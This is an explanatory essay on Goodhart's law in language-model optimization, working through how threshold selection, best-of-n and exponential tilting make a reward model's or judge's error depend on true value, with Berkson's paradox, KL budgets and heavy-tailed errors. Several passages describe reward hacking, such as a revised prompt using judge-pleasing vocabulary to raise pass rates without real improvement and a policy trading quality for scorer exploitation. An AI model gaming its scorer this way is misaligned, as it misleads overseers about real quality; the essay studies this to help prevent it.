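# How optimization makes proxy error and true value dependent

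## Proxy scores, errors and the base distribution

Language-model developers often improve a model by optimizing it against a *proxy score*, a number that is easy to compute and roughly tracks something they care about but cannot measure at scale. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt. Sometimes it comes from an "LLM judge", a general-purpose language model with a grading rubric. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) is a warning about relying on such a score once a system optimizes for it.

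Suppose a reward model's errors are independent of quality among the answers a language model gives before optimization, so the reward model overrates bad answers as often, and by as much, as good ones. If the language model is then trained to score high, are the errors still independent of quality among its new answers? Several theorems about Goodhart's law assume independence before optimization and draw conclusions about the optimized answers, so their results depend heavily on that assumption.

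Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a toy case in which the ordinary and the optimized answers differ sharply. An untuned model gives a good answer with probability 1 − ε and one of many bad answers otherwise. An expert would give the good answer 0 and each bad answer −1. The judge gives the good answer 0 and each bad answer +γ, so its mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1 that comes to 0.004, and a spot check of a hundred answers has a 90% chance of turning up no mistake at all. But multiply each answer's probability by e^(10 × score), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and bad answers make up about 96% of the output. (That recipe is a standard idealization of training; more on it below.)

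The scorer's errors in this example depend on quality even before tuning. Every answer it overrates is bad, but the untuned model produces very few of them. A scorer can therefore look accurate on typical answers even when its errors aren't independent of quality, so independence has to be stated carefully.

### Value, error and score

Write V for the true value of an output, U for its proxy score, and X = U − V for the error, so that

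U = V + X.

With the prompt and the scorer fixed, all three are functions of the output. The same answer gets the same score every time, and therefore the same error. Nothing about X is random until one specifies a distribution that produces the outputs, which makes "X is independent of V" a claim about a scorer *and* a distribution together. Four possible answers are enough to show it:

| Answer | V | X | U | Probability under policy A | Probability under policy B |
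|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad, scored correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| bad, overrated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| good, scored correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| good, overrated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under policy A, good and bad answers each have a 50% chance of being overrated, so error is independent of value. Under policy B, with the same scorer, an answer is overrated exactly when it is bad.

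The *base distribution* is the distribution of outputs before optimization, and the *base policy* is the system that produces them. "Independence at the base" means independence under that distribution. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, likewise take every expectation over a declared distribution of candidate responses. They write a judge's score as the sum of target quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies with the response. The offset absorbs the average error, so the remaining error has mean zero by construction, but only under the declared distribution. The offset does not harm selection, because a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer still ranks the answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

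Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot determine how much of each score is quality and how much is error. Any function of the response with mean zero under the declared distribution can be added to the quality and subtracted from the error without changing any score. A belief about how X relates to V therefore needs evidence from outside the scorer, such as expert labels.

### Independence, unbiasedness and zero correlation

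People sometimes use these three conditions interchangeably, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- X and V are *independent* when P(X ∈ A and V ∈ B) = P(X ∈ A) · P(V ∈ B) for all sets A and B. Knowing V then gives no information about X, whether about its average, its spread or its extremes.
- X is *unbiased* when E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. The average error is zero at each level of quality, but its spread may vary with quality.
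- X and V are *uncorrelated* when E[XV] = E[X] · E[V]. This rules out a straight-line trend and nothing else.

For an error with mean zero, independence implies unbiasedness, and unbiasedness implies zero correlation. The converses do not hold in general, but they do when V and X are jointly normal, which is perhaps why the three conditions are so easy to confuse.

The weakest condition, zero correlation between error and true value, does not ensure that a proxy score separates bad outputs from middling ones. Let the true value V be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the error be X = V² − 2/3. V and X are uncorrelated, but the proxy score V + X is 4/3 for the good output and −2/3 for both the middling and the bad ones.

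Optimization can fail to keep raising true value even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If only outputs scoring above a cutoff are kept, then as the cutoff rises, nearly all of them come from this band, because only those outputs have an error that can raise their scores. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. Working through the densities gives 1 instead, because outputs near the top of the band need the least error to pass the cutoff, but the paper's point still holds because the average stays bounded. If the error had variance 4 at every level of quality, independently of V, the average true value at score u would be u/5, which grows without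 limit, so making the scorer perfect on the best outputs worsens the result of optimizing against it.

The error X is defined as U − V, but it can still be independent of V, as it is under policy A in the table above. In the discussion under *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the split into V and X is artificial, because X is computed from U and V and so is not independent of V, and because a badly misspecified score may have no "true" component for an error to perturb. The commenter is right to expect dependence from an arbitrary scorer. If U and V are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between X and V is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

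A reply from one of Kwa and colleagues defended the split for scores that leave out an additive part of V, or that include an additive extra such as a way of tricking the overseer, and conceded that independence was probably the biggest weakness of the analysis. (Leaving out part of V makes X equal to minus the missing part, which will rarely be independent of V. The additive extra is the better case for the assumption.)

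### Optimization as a change of distribution

Optimization replaces the base distribution over outputs with another one, whatever the method. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes optimization this way, and Wahi applies the same view to training, selection among samples and edits to a persistent prompt. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt changed the distribution of outputs without any change to the model's weights. The new prompt adopted vocabulary that a judge scored well, which raised the judge's pass rate for rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

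If an output has probability p₀(y) at the base and p(y) afterwards, the ratio w(y) = p(y)/p₀(y) describes the whole change, provided the optimized policy produces nothing that was impossible at the base. The new average of V is the base average of w · V, and the new relation between V and X likewise depends on which outputs w favours. Four ways of producing such a change come up repeatedly:

- Threshold selection keeps the base outputs whose score exceeds a cutoff and discards the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use it as their basic model of selection pressure.
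- Best-of-n draws n base outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training and returns only what the base policy can produce, though a large n brings up outputs that the base policy produces very rarely.
- The KL-penalized objective is the expected score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base (defined just below). When an exact optimum exists, it multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β) and renormalizes. This is *exponential tilting*, and the toy judge above faced it with β = 0.1.
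- Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters step by step so that high-scoring answers become more probable, often with the KL penalty in the objective. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume for simplicity that training ends exactly at the tilted distribution. A real run need not, because all outputs share the same parameters, and an update can shift probability between answers that have equal scores.

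The KL divergence of a new distribution p from the base p₀ is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) ),

the average, *under the new distribution*, of the log of the probability ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Threshold selection gives the simplest example. If the surviving outputs had total base probability q, each becomes 1/q times as probable and the divergence is −log q, so keeping the top thousandth costs 6.9 nats. For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, with equality when scores never tie. That is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried. They also warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, having found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n does.

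### Tails and catastrophic Goodhart

How much an optimizer can gain from error depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *light-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential. A standard normal variable, which is light-tailed, exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and 10 about once in 10²³. A variable that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1) is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 5 once in 25 draws and 10 once in 100.

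*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes many such cases with a single parameter θ. The tails fall like exp(−x^θ), so θ = 2 gives normal-like tails, θ = 1 exponential ones and θ below 1 heavy ones. The largest of n draws then grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which for n = 1,000 is 2.6 at θ = 2 and 48 at θ = 1/2. A model with a finite set of possible outputs has bounded scores, so strictly speaking it cannot have a heavy tail. In practice, "heavy-tailed" means that a heavy-tailed distribution fits well over the range the scores cover.

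Heavy tails matter for the KL penalty because KL divergence is an average under the new policy, so outputs that the policy rarely produces can add little to it, even if they were far rarer before. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Scores above 1,000 then have probability one in a million and average 2,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand doubles the overall average score from 2 to 4, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. Using a threshold higher than 1,000 gives the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence.

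Kwa and colleagues prove theorems about this. If the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence keeps its average near the base level. They call this outcome, in which the score rises without limit and true value ends no higher than it began, *catastrophic Goodhart*. These results hold even if error and true value are dependent, but the remaining ones assume that the two are independent under the base distribution. Under threshold selection, an error with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value brings average true value back to its base level. If error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, threshold selection and exponential tilting can both raise true value without limit, under some further conditions on the tails. This reassuring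 result therefore depends on independence, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues write seems to fail in practice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak law, where over-optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. In one of their examples, true value is exponentially distributed, and large, heavy-tailed errors occur with small true values. Raising the threshold then drives average true value to 0, below its base mean of 1. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, whereas lighter tails are safer in the independent case.

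### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The researcher Scott Garrabrant classified Goodhart effects as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Causal effects involve interventions on the system, and adversarial effects involve agents with their own goals. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, and the distinction between them closely matches whether proxy error and true value are independent.

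*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for V + X selects for X as well as for V. With independent normal value and error, both with mean zero, Gao and colleagues give the average true value at score u as u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is real. The score disappoints, but a higher score still means higher true value on average, so this model alone cannot produce a decline. (Independent errors with heavy tails are regressional too, and there the effect is much less mild.)

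*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relation between score and value differs from the one observed in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the scorer learned an approximation that is good enough for the outputs it was fitted to but poor elsewhere. In a *change of regime*, the relation itself differs in the extreme region, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and an optimized policy can reach lengths at which longer is no longer better. Among such answers, the size of the error depends on how much value the extra length has lost, so error and true value are not independent.

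Dependence between error and value in an optimized policy can have three sources. Selection on the score creates some dependence even when value and error start out independent, because both contribute to the score (Berkson's paradox). Some may already have been in the base distribution, confined to outputs too rare for anyone to notice, as with the judge that overrated one answer in a thousand. Training can add more by changing the mix of outputs that have a given score, so that a score of 8 after training no longer corresponds to the same mixture of value and error as a score of 8 before it.

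## Why selecting on a score makes independent error and value dependent

Epidemiologists have studied Berkson's paradox mainly as a problem in medical data, but their results also determine which optimizers make value and error dependent when the two start out independent, and whether that dependence is positive or negative.

### Berkson's hospital patients

In the 1940s some doctors believed that diabetes was connected with cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), and even removed gallbladders to treat diabetes. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned that hospital records could show such a connection even if the two diseases were unrelated in the population.

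Downey gives a simplified version in *Jumping to Conclusions*. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, independently. Each disease gives a 5% chance of being hospitalized, so people with both have a 9.75% chance. People with neither have a 1% chance. Among the hospital's patients, 13.4% of those without diabetes have cholecystitis, but only 5.7% of those with diabetes do. This is because a patient without diabetes must be in hospital for something else, and cholecystitis is a likely cause, whereas diabetes is already enough to explain a diabetic patient's stay.

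Hospital admission is a *collider* here, a variable with two causes (the name comes from the two arrows that meet at it in a causal diagram). Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that many biases in epidemiology, from volunteer bias to bias from patients dropping out of trials, arise because the researcher looks only at cases with a particular value of a common effect, which makes its causes associated. Selecting on a consequence of the collider has the same result, so filtering on a judge's pass/fail verdict also creates an association if the verdict depends on the score. The association isn't a sampling accident, so more data won't remove it.

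The association can be positive or negative, although the usual explanation suggests that it must be negative. In *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) take two sets of admission rates from Berkson's paper and adapt the second. They apply both sets to the same population, in which diabetes and cholecystitis are independent. The last row gives the odds ratio among patients, which is the odds of cholecystitis for diabetic patients divided by the odds for other patients. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

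| | Rates that link the diseases positively | Rates that link them negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with neither disease | 0.41% | 0.5% |
| Admitted with diabetes only | 0.56% | 5.5% |
| Admitted with cholecystitis only | 0.45% | 3.0% |
| Admitted with both | 0.93% | 10.2% |
| Odds ratio among patients | 1.50 | 0.31 |

The sign of the association among admitted patients depends on how much having both diseases multiplies the chance of admission, compared with the *product* of their separate effects. In the right-hand column, diabetes alone multiplies the chance by 11 and cholecystitis alone by 6. Together they multiply it by about 20, far less than the product of 66, and the association is negative. In the left-hand column, the separate factors are about 1.4 and 1.1, with a product of about 1.5. The actual factor for both diseases is 2.3, and the association is positive. If the factor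 for both had equalled the product, the diseases would have stayed independent among the patients. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this comparison always gives the sign when two independent causes each take two values.

(Other diseases matter too. Peijnenburg (2025), in *Beyond Berkson*, shows that adding a third disease can flip the association from negative to positive, though not if the third disease is independent of each of the first two and of having at least one of them.)

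For a proxy score, the outputs correspond to the people, and V and X correspond to the diseases. The optimizer's chance of selecting an output depends on U = V + X. The causal diagram shows X as a cause of the score, although X is defined as U − V. This doesn't affect the argument, which uses only probabilities, and the diagram is just a convenient way to picture them.

### Two coins

Let the true value V and the error X be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, so that the four combinations are equally likely. The optimizer has access only to their sum, the score. It can discard every output that scores below 1, or it can double an output's weight for each extra point of score, which gives the four combinations weights of 1, 2, 2 and 4.

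| V | X | U | Base probability | After keeping U ≥ 1 | After weighting by 2^U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Keeping only outputs with U ≥ 1 leaves three equally likely outputs. The averages of V and X both rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The average of VX is 1/3, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. Each variance is 2/9, so the correlation is −1/2. Every remaining output with no value has an error of 1, because without the error it would have failed the cutoff.

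So the cutoff has raised average value and also made value negatively correlated with error. Both can be true because the correlation is among the surviving outputs, while the gain in value is relative to the base. Average value rose because the only output the cutoff removed was worthless.

The weights 1, 2, 2, 4 also bring the average of V to 6/9 = 2/3, but they keep V and X independent. Both equal 1 with probability 4/9 = 2/3 × 2/3, and the probabilities of the other three cells factor in the same way. These weights also change the distribution less than the cutoff does, with a KL divergence from the base of 0.113 nats compared with log(4/3) = 0.288 nats.

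This second method is exponential tilting with β = 1/log 2, or about 1.44. One way to do it is to accept outputs at random, with probability 1/4 for a score of 0, 1/2 for a score of 1, and 1 for a score of 2. Value and error each double the chance of acceptance, and together they quadruple it, which is the condition under which Berkson's diseases would have stayed independent.

The rise in V in both columns has a general explanation. Suppose V and X are independent at the base, and the optimizer's weight w(u) never falls as the score u rises. Averaged over the possible errors, an output of value v gets weight E₀[w(v + X)], where E₀ is the average under the base distribution. This average weight cannot fall as v rises, so the reweighting either moves probability towards higher values or leaves it where it was. So when value and error start out independent, the dependence that selection creates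 between them never lowers average value below its base level. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, average value returns to that level under heavy-tailed error, which is the worst result this kind of selection can produce.

### Which weights preserve independence

The same reasoning works for any V and X that are independent at the base. After an optimizer reweights outputs by score, the joint probability (or density) of value and error is

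p(v, x) = p₀(v) · p₀(x) · w(v + x).

V and X are independent under p exactly when the right-hand side is a function of v times a function of x. The first two factors already have this form, so independence depends on whether w(v + x) = a(v) · b(x) for some functions a and b.

If it does, then raising the value by one unit multiplies the weight by a factor that may depend on v but not on x. But w depends only on the sum. Starting from a given value and trying different errors means starting from different scores, so the factor has to be the same wherever the score starts. A function that grows by the same factor with every equal step is an exponential:

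w(u) = c · exp(λu).

This is exponential tilting with λ = 1/β. So among optimizers that reweight outputs by score, tilting is essentially the only one that keeps value and error independent if they were independent before.

The derivation needs w to be positive and V and X to range over intervals or over steps of the same size. Without those conditions there are exceptions, mostly uninteresting. Keeping only the coin outputs with U = 2 fixes both V and X at 1, and two constants are independent. If errors came only in steps of 10 while values were 0 or 1, we could recover both V and X from the score, and many more weights would factor.

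Tilting can be read as a Bayesian update. If the base distribution is a prior over outputs and exp(U/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, the tilted distribution is the posterior. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), the evidence consists of one observation about V and a separate one about X, so V and X stay independent. A cutoff amounts to learning only that V + X is at least t, and learning V then changes what one should think about X.

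Epidemiologists have the same result in their own terms. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the log of the probability of selection as

δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

for an exposure X and an outcome Y. For a yes/no outcome, selection multiplies the odds ratio by exp(δ₃). For a normally distributed outcome with residual variance σ², it adds δ₃σ² to the slope of Y on X. Either way the bias vanishes exactly when δ₃ = 0, meaning that the two variables have separate multiplicative effects on selection. Exposure and outcome can have quite different effects there, and the effects can even be nonlinear. An optimizer that sees only a score has much less freedom, because it cannot treat a point of value differently from a point of error. That is what narrows "multiplicative" down to "exponential".

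The odds-ratio result also covers variables that were already associated before selection. Tilting therefore leaves the odds ratio between any two levels of value and any two levels of error as it was at the base, whatever it was. (The correlation can still change, since it depends on how common the different levels are as well as on the odds ratios.)

### The direction of the dependence

Take two levels of value, v < v′, and two levels of error, x < x′. Among the four outputs that combine them, independence at the base makes the odds ratio 1. After reweighting it is

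w(v + x) · w(v′ + x′) / [ w(v + x′) · w(v′ + x) ].

The numerator contains the lowest and highest of the four scores, and the denominator contains the two in between. Both pairs have the same sum, so the curvature of the log weight, log w, determines whether it is higher on average at the two extremes or at the two middle points.

If log w curves downwards, each extra point of score increases the weight by a smaller proportion than the last, and the weight is called *log-concave*. The odds ratio is then at most 1, and value and error become negatively dependent. If log w curves upwards, the weight is *log-convex* and the dependence is positive. If log w is a straight line, the weight is exponential and value and error stay independent. The dependence is stronger than a correlation, because under a log-concave weight a higher value shifts the whole distribution of errors downwards.

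Applying this to actual optimizers is mostly a matter of writing down their weights.

| Optimizer | Weight on an output with score u | Shape of log w | Dependence created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold selection, quantilizer | 0 below the cutoff, 1/q above it | concave | negative |
| Best-of-n | n · F(u)^(n−1) | usually concave | negative |
| Exponential tilting | proportional to exp(u/β) | straight | none |
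| Tilting on a score capped at c | proportional to exp(min(u, c)/β) | concave | negative |
| Chi-squared penalty in place of KL | linear in u, never below 0 | concave | negative |
| A mixture of base and tilted outputs | a constant plus an exponential | convex | positive |

A *quantilizer* samples at random from the top fraction q of base outputs as ranked by score, which makes it threshold selection with the cutoff set by a percentage. (Its appeal lies in a guarantee that a later section covers.)

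For best-of-n, F(u) is the probability that a base output scores at most u. An output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(u)^(n − 1) if ties never happen. Log F is concave for normal scores. For any single-peaked distribution, it is concave above the peak, where most winning outputs fall. If scores form two separate clusters, F is nearly flat in the gap between them and then climbs again, and the dependence can reverse there.

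The chi-squared penalty uses the average squared distance of the weights from 1 instead of the KL divergence. Under this penalty, the optimal weights increase linearly with the score, so value and error have additive effects on selection. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) proves the corresponding result for medical studies. If two variables both raise the chance of selection and their effects are additive, the odds ratio between them is no higher among the selected than in the population.

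It is easy to create positive dependence by accident when pooling data. Suppose a developer combines outputs from before and after training and has experts label them all. Even if value and error are independent within each half, both are higher on average in the trained half, so they are positively dependent in the pool.

### Normal value and error

With V and X both standard normal one can calculate everything, and compare the optimizers at the same KL divergence.

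Besides the score U = V + X, consider the difference D = V − X. At the base, both are normal with variance 2, and they are independent of each other. Reweighting by score changes the distribution of U but cannot touch D, whose variance stays at 2. Since Cov(V, X) = [Var(U) − Var(D)]/4 in all cases, the correlation between value and error after any reweighting by score is

(Var(U) − 2) / (Var(U) + 2),

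where Var(U) is the variance of the score *after* optimization. The sign therefore depends on a single comparison. An optimizer that narrows the spread of scores makes value and error negatively correlated, and one that widens it makes them positively correlated. Tilting shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards without changing its width.

| Optimizer | KL divergence (nats) | Average V | Correlation of V and X |
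|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 2.3% | 3.78 | 1.68 | −0.79 |
| Tilting, β = 0.51 | 3.78 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | −0.69 |
| Tilting, β = 0.53 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Half base outputs, half tilted with β = 0.51 | below 1.9 | 0.97 | +0.49 |

The top 2.3% of outputs score more than two standard deviations above average. Among them, the variance of the score drops from 2 to 0.23, which gives the correlation of −0.79 between error and value. For the same KL divergence, tilting gets about 16% more value than this cutoff and about 7% more than best-of-100. So best-of-n is between the cutoff and tilting in both the value it gains and the dependence it creates, but its dependence is closer to the cutoff's.

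The correlation between error and value does not measure how much damage selection does. As the cutoff rises in this model, the surviving scores bunch up just above it, so their variance goes to 0 and the correlation goes to −1. Meanwhile, the average of V is half the average score, so it grows without limit.

Suppose experts audit a scorer by labeling a batch of best-of-100 outputs, and they find a correlation of −0.7 between true value and the scorer's error. A scorer whose errors were independent of true value before selection would produce the same correlation, so the result doesn't show that the scorer systematically overrates bad answers. A correlation near zero would be suspicious, because it would suggest that value and error were positively correlated before selection and that selection cancelled the correlation.

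Downey has real data in which selection cancels out a correlation. Among about 1,400 Americans who took the SAT, verbal and math scores had a correlation of 0.73. If an imaginary college admits everyone whose total score passes a cutoff, the correlation among admitted students falls to 0.39 at a cutoff of 1000, to −0.02 at 1200 and to −0.41 at 1400. Someone who studied only the students admitted at 1200 would conclude that the two skills are unrelated. Narrowing the range of totals also makes the correlation more negative. If the college keeps only students between 1200 and 1300, because higher scorers go elsewhere, the correlation is −0.84.

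### Where the KL divergence goes

Tilting beats the cutoff because it doesn't spend any of its KL divergence on making value and error dependent. When V and X are independent at the base, the KL divergence of any policy that reweights by score splits into three parts:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p_V ‖ p₀_V) + KL(p_X ‖ p₀_X) + I(V; X).

The first part measures how far the distribution of value has moved, and the second measures how far the distribution of error has moved. The third part, the *mutual information*, measures how far value and error are from independence under the new policy. It is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise.

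For the coins, both methods shift the distributions of V and X from fifty-fifty to two-thirds, a change of 0.057 nats each. The cutoff also adds 0.174 nats of dependence between V and X. In the normal example, the cutoff's 3.78 nats consist of about 1.48 for value, 1.48 for error and 0.82 for dependence. Tilting divides all 3.78 nats equally between value and error.

Nothing in a score-only optimizer can avoid the part spent on error, since it cannot raise V without raising X. How much does that cost? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a useful yardstick. They consider responses whose true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a base policy that chooses without regard to reward. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base can raise average true reward by at most

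σ · √(2K).

The proof uses a standard inequality, which bounds the average of any quantity under the new policy by K plus the log of the average of its exponential under the base policy. Applying this to t times the gain in reward shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives the formula σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 3.78, the limit is 2.75, which tilting would reach if the score had no error.

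If the error is normal, independent of value and has the same variance, half the budget goes to error. Putting the other half into the formula gives √3.78 = 1.94, the figure in the table. More generally, if V has variance 1 and the error has variance s², the share that goes to value is 1/(1 + s²).

(Aouad and colleagues also prove a second limit, σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the preference data and p is the chance that a given response suits the prompt. Beyond K of roughly log(pM), extra KL divergence can't buy more true reward, because the data don't contain the information needed to find it. In their experiments a law of this form fitted both best-of-n and tilting well.)

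If β is fixed, independent error has no effect on value under tilting. Because exp(U/β) factors, the new distribution of V is proportional to p₀(v) · exp(v/β), which does not depend on X and is the same as a perfect scorer would produce. The error only adds KL divergence. If the developer instead fixes the KL divergence, the error uses up part of it. An error that adds more divergence then forces a larger β, which tilts V less toward high values.

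How much of the budget the error uses depends far more on its tail than on its variance. The four errors below are all independent of a standard normal V, with the tilting adjusted to use 3.78 nats in each case.

| Error at the base | Variance of error | KL spent on V | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.78 | 2.75 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 100 for one output in a million, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

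In the last row, the error has a hundredth of the variance of the normal error but does far more harm. Raising the share of outputs that exploit the error from one in a million to about one in three uses most of the 3.78 nats and adds 32 points to the average score. No improvement in V could add as much. Value and error remain exactly independent, so the outputs that exploit the error are on average as good as the ones that don't, and almost all of them are mediocre.

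Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a looser argument. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how severely. If the KL divergence has a fixed cap and the score is already high, giving up some quality to allow more severe exploitation raises the score much more than exploiting less often does. They think average value would then probably end up near its base level.

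### When the tilted distribution does not exist

Tilting a distribution requires dividing by the average of exp(U/β) under the base distribution, so that the new probabilities sum to one. If the error X is heavy-tailed, unbounded above, and independent of value, that average is infinite for every β, because exp(X/β) grows faster than the probability of large errors shrinks. The tilted distribution then doesn't exist, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. So the only reweighting by score that keeps error and value independent is unavailable, and a training run ends at some other distribution that depends on when it stops.

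Exponential error is a borderline case. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the tilted distribution exists only for β above 1. A standard normal V has average 1/β after tilting, so its average never reaches 1, however much KL divergence the developer allows. Tilting can raise value without limit only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, which is a stricter condition than having a light tail in the loose sense.

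Real scores are bounded, so the tilted distribution exists in practice, but the last row of the table above shows that this helps little when the bound is high. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and a low bound helps much more in the example of the one-in-a-million error. Suppose the developer caps the score at 5, which a standard normal V almost never exceeds. An output with the 100-point error now scores 5 rather than 100. At 3.78 nats, the cap raises average value from 0.13 to about 2.7, nearly what a perfect scorer would give.

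The cap also makes value and error dependent. About 2% of the outputs still get their high scores from error. Nearly all of these reach the cap regardless of quality, so their average value is 0, while the other outputs average about 2.7. Without the cap, value and error were independent and the optimizer achieved almost nothing.

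## What selection on the score leaves unchanged

The average true value of the outputs at each score is a much better guide to what an optimizer achieves than the dependence between V and X, which the capped score showed to be a poor one. Reweighting the outputs by score cannot change these averages.

### True value at a given score

Suppose the optimized policy gives each output the probability p₀(y) · w(U(y)), so that the weight depends only on the score. Among outputs with score u, the share that have true value v is then

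P(V = v | U = u) = w(u) · P₀(V = v, U = u) / [ w(u) · P₀(U = u) ] = P₀(V = v | U = u).

Every output at score u has the same weight, so the weight cancels. Whatever mixture of good and bad outputs had a score of 8 before optimization, the same mixture has a score of 8 afterwards. Write m(u) for the average true value of base outputs with score u. The average true value under the optimized policy is

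E[V] = Σ p(u) · m(u),

where p(u) is the probability that the optimized policy produces a score of u (for continuous scores, the sum becomes an integral). Nothing in the proof depends on how V and X are related at the base.

With the two coins, m(0) = 0, m(1) = 1/2 and m(2) = 1. The cutoff produced scores of 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the average value was 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3. Tilting produced scores of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, which also gives an average value of 2/3. The two methods created different amounts of dependence, but we can calculate the gain in value from each using only m(u) and the new distribution of scores.

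At a fixed score u, the error X is u − V, so an output with a higher true value V has a smaller error. This trade-off exists before any selection. Selection only changes how much probability each score gets, which changes the correlation between V and X.

This makes m(u) useful to measure in an audit. Best-of-n selects on the score alone, so the average value that experts find *at each score* is the same among best-of-100 outputs as among base outputs. A developer who knows m(u) over a range of scores can predict average value for any cutoff, n or β that keeps the outputs in that range.

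*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) contains an identity that shows what happens when selection uses something besides the score. Let Y be an outcome of 0 or 1, S a score between 0 and 1, and R = Y − S the residual (the error with its sign reversed). Let A be 1 for the cases that survive selection. Within a bin b of scores, if a fraction π of the cases survive, then

E[R | A = 1, b] = E[R | b] + Cov(R, A | b) / π.

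If the bin contains a single score and survival depends only on the score, the covariance is zero and the average residual stays the same. If reviewers also remove some answers that look wrong, survival depends on quality even among answers with the same score, and the average residual changes. In a wide bin, the average residual can shift even when selection is on the score alone, because the survivors come mostly from the upper end of the bin. An auditor who compares outputs scoring between 7 and 9 before and after best-of-n could mistake this shift for a change in the scorer's accuracy.

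### Range restriction in test validation

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure how well a college's entrance exam predicts grades, because only admitted students have grades. Those students' exam scores cover a narrow range, which lowers the correlation between scores and grades. *The effect of range restriction on personnel selection* credits Karl Pearson with identifying this effect in 1903. The *regression line*, written m(u) here, is the average grade at each exam score. It stays the same as long as the exam alone decides who gets in.

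Take standard normal V and X again. At the base, the correlation between true value and score is 0.71. Among the top 2.3% of outputs it is only 0.32, although m(u) = u/2 at every score. A standard formula, known as Thorndike's Case 2, recovers the first correlation from the second. In the notation of RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, r is the correlation among the selected cases, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and S is the standard deviation of everyone's scores. The correlation for everyone is then

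R = r · S / ( s · √(1 − r² + r² · S²/s²) ).

With r = 0.32, s = 0.48 and S = 1.41, this gives R = 0.71.

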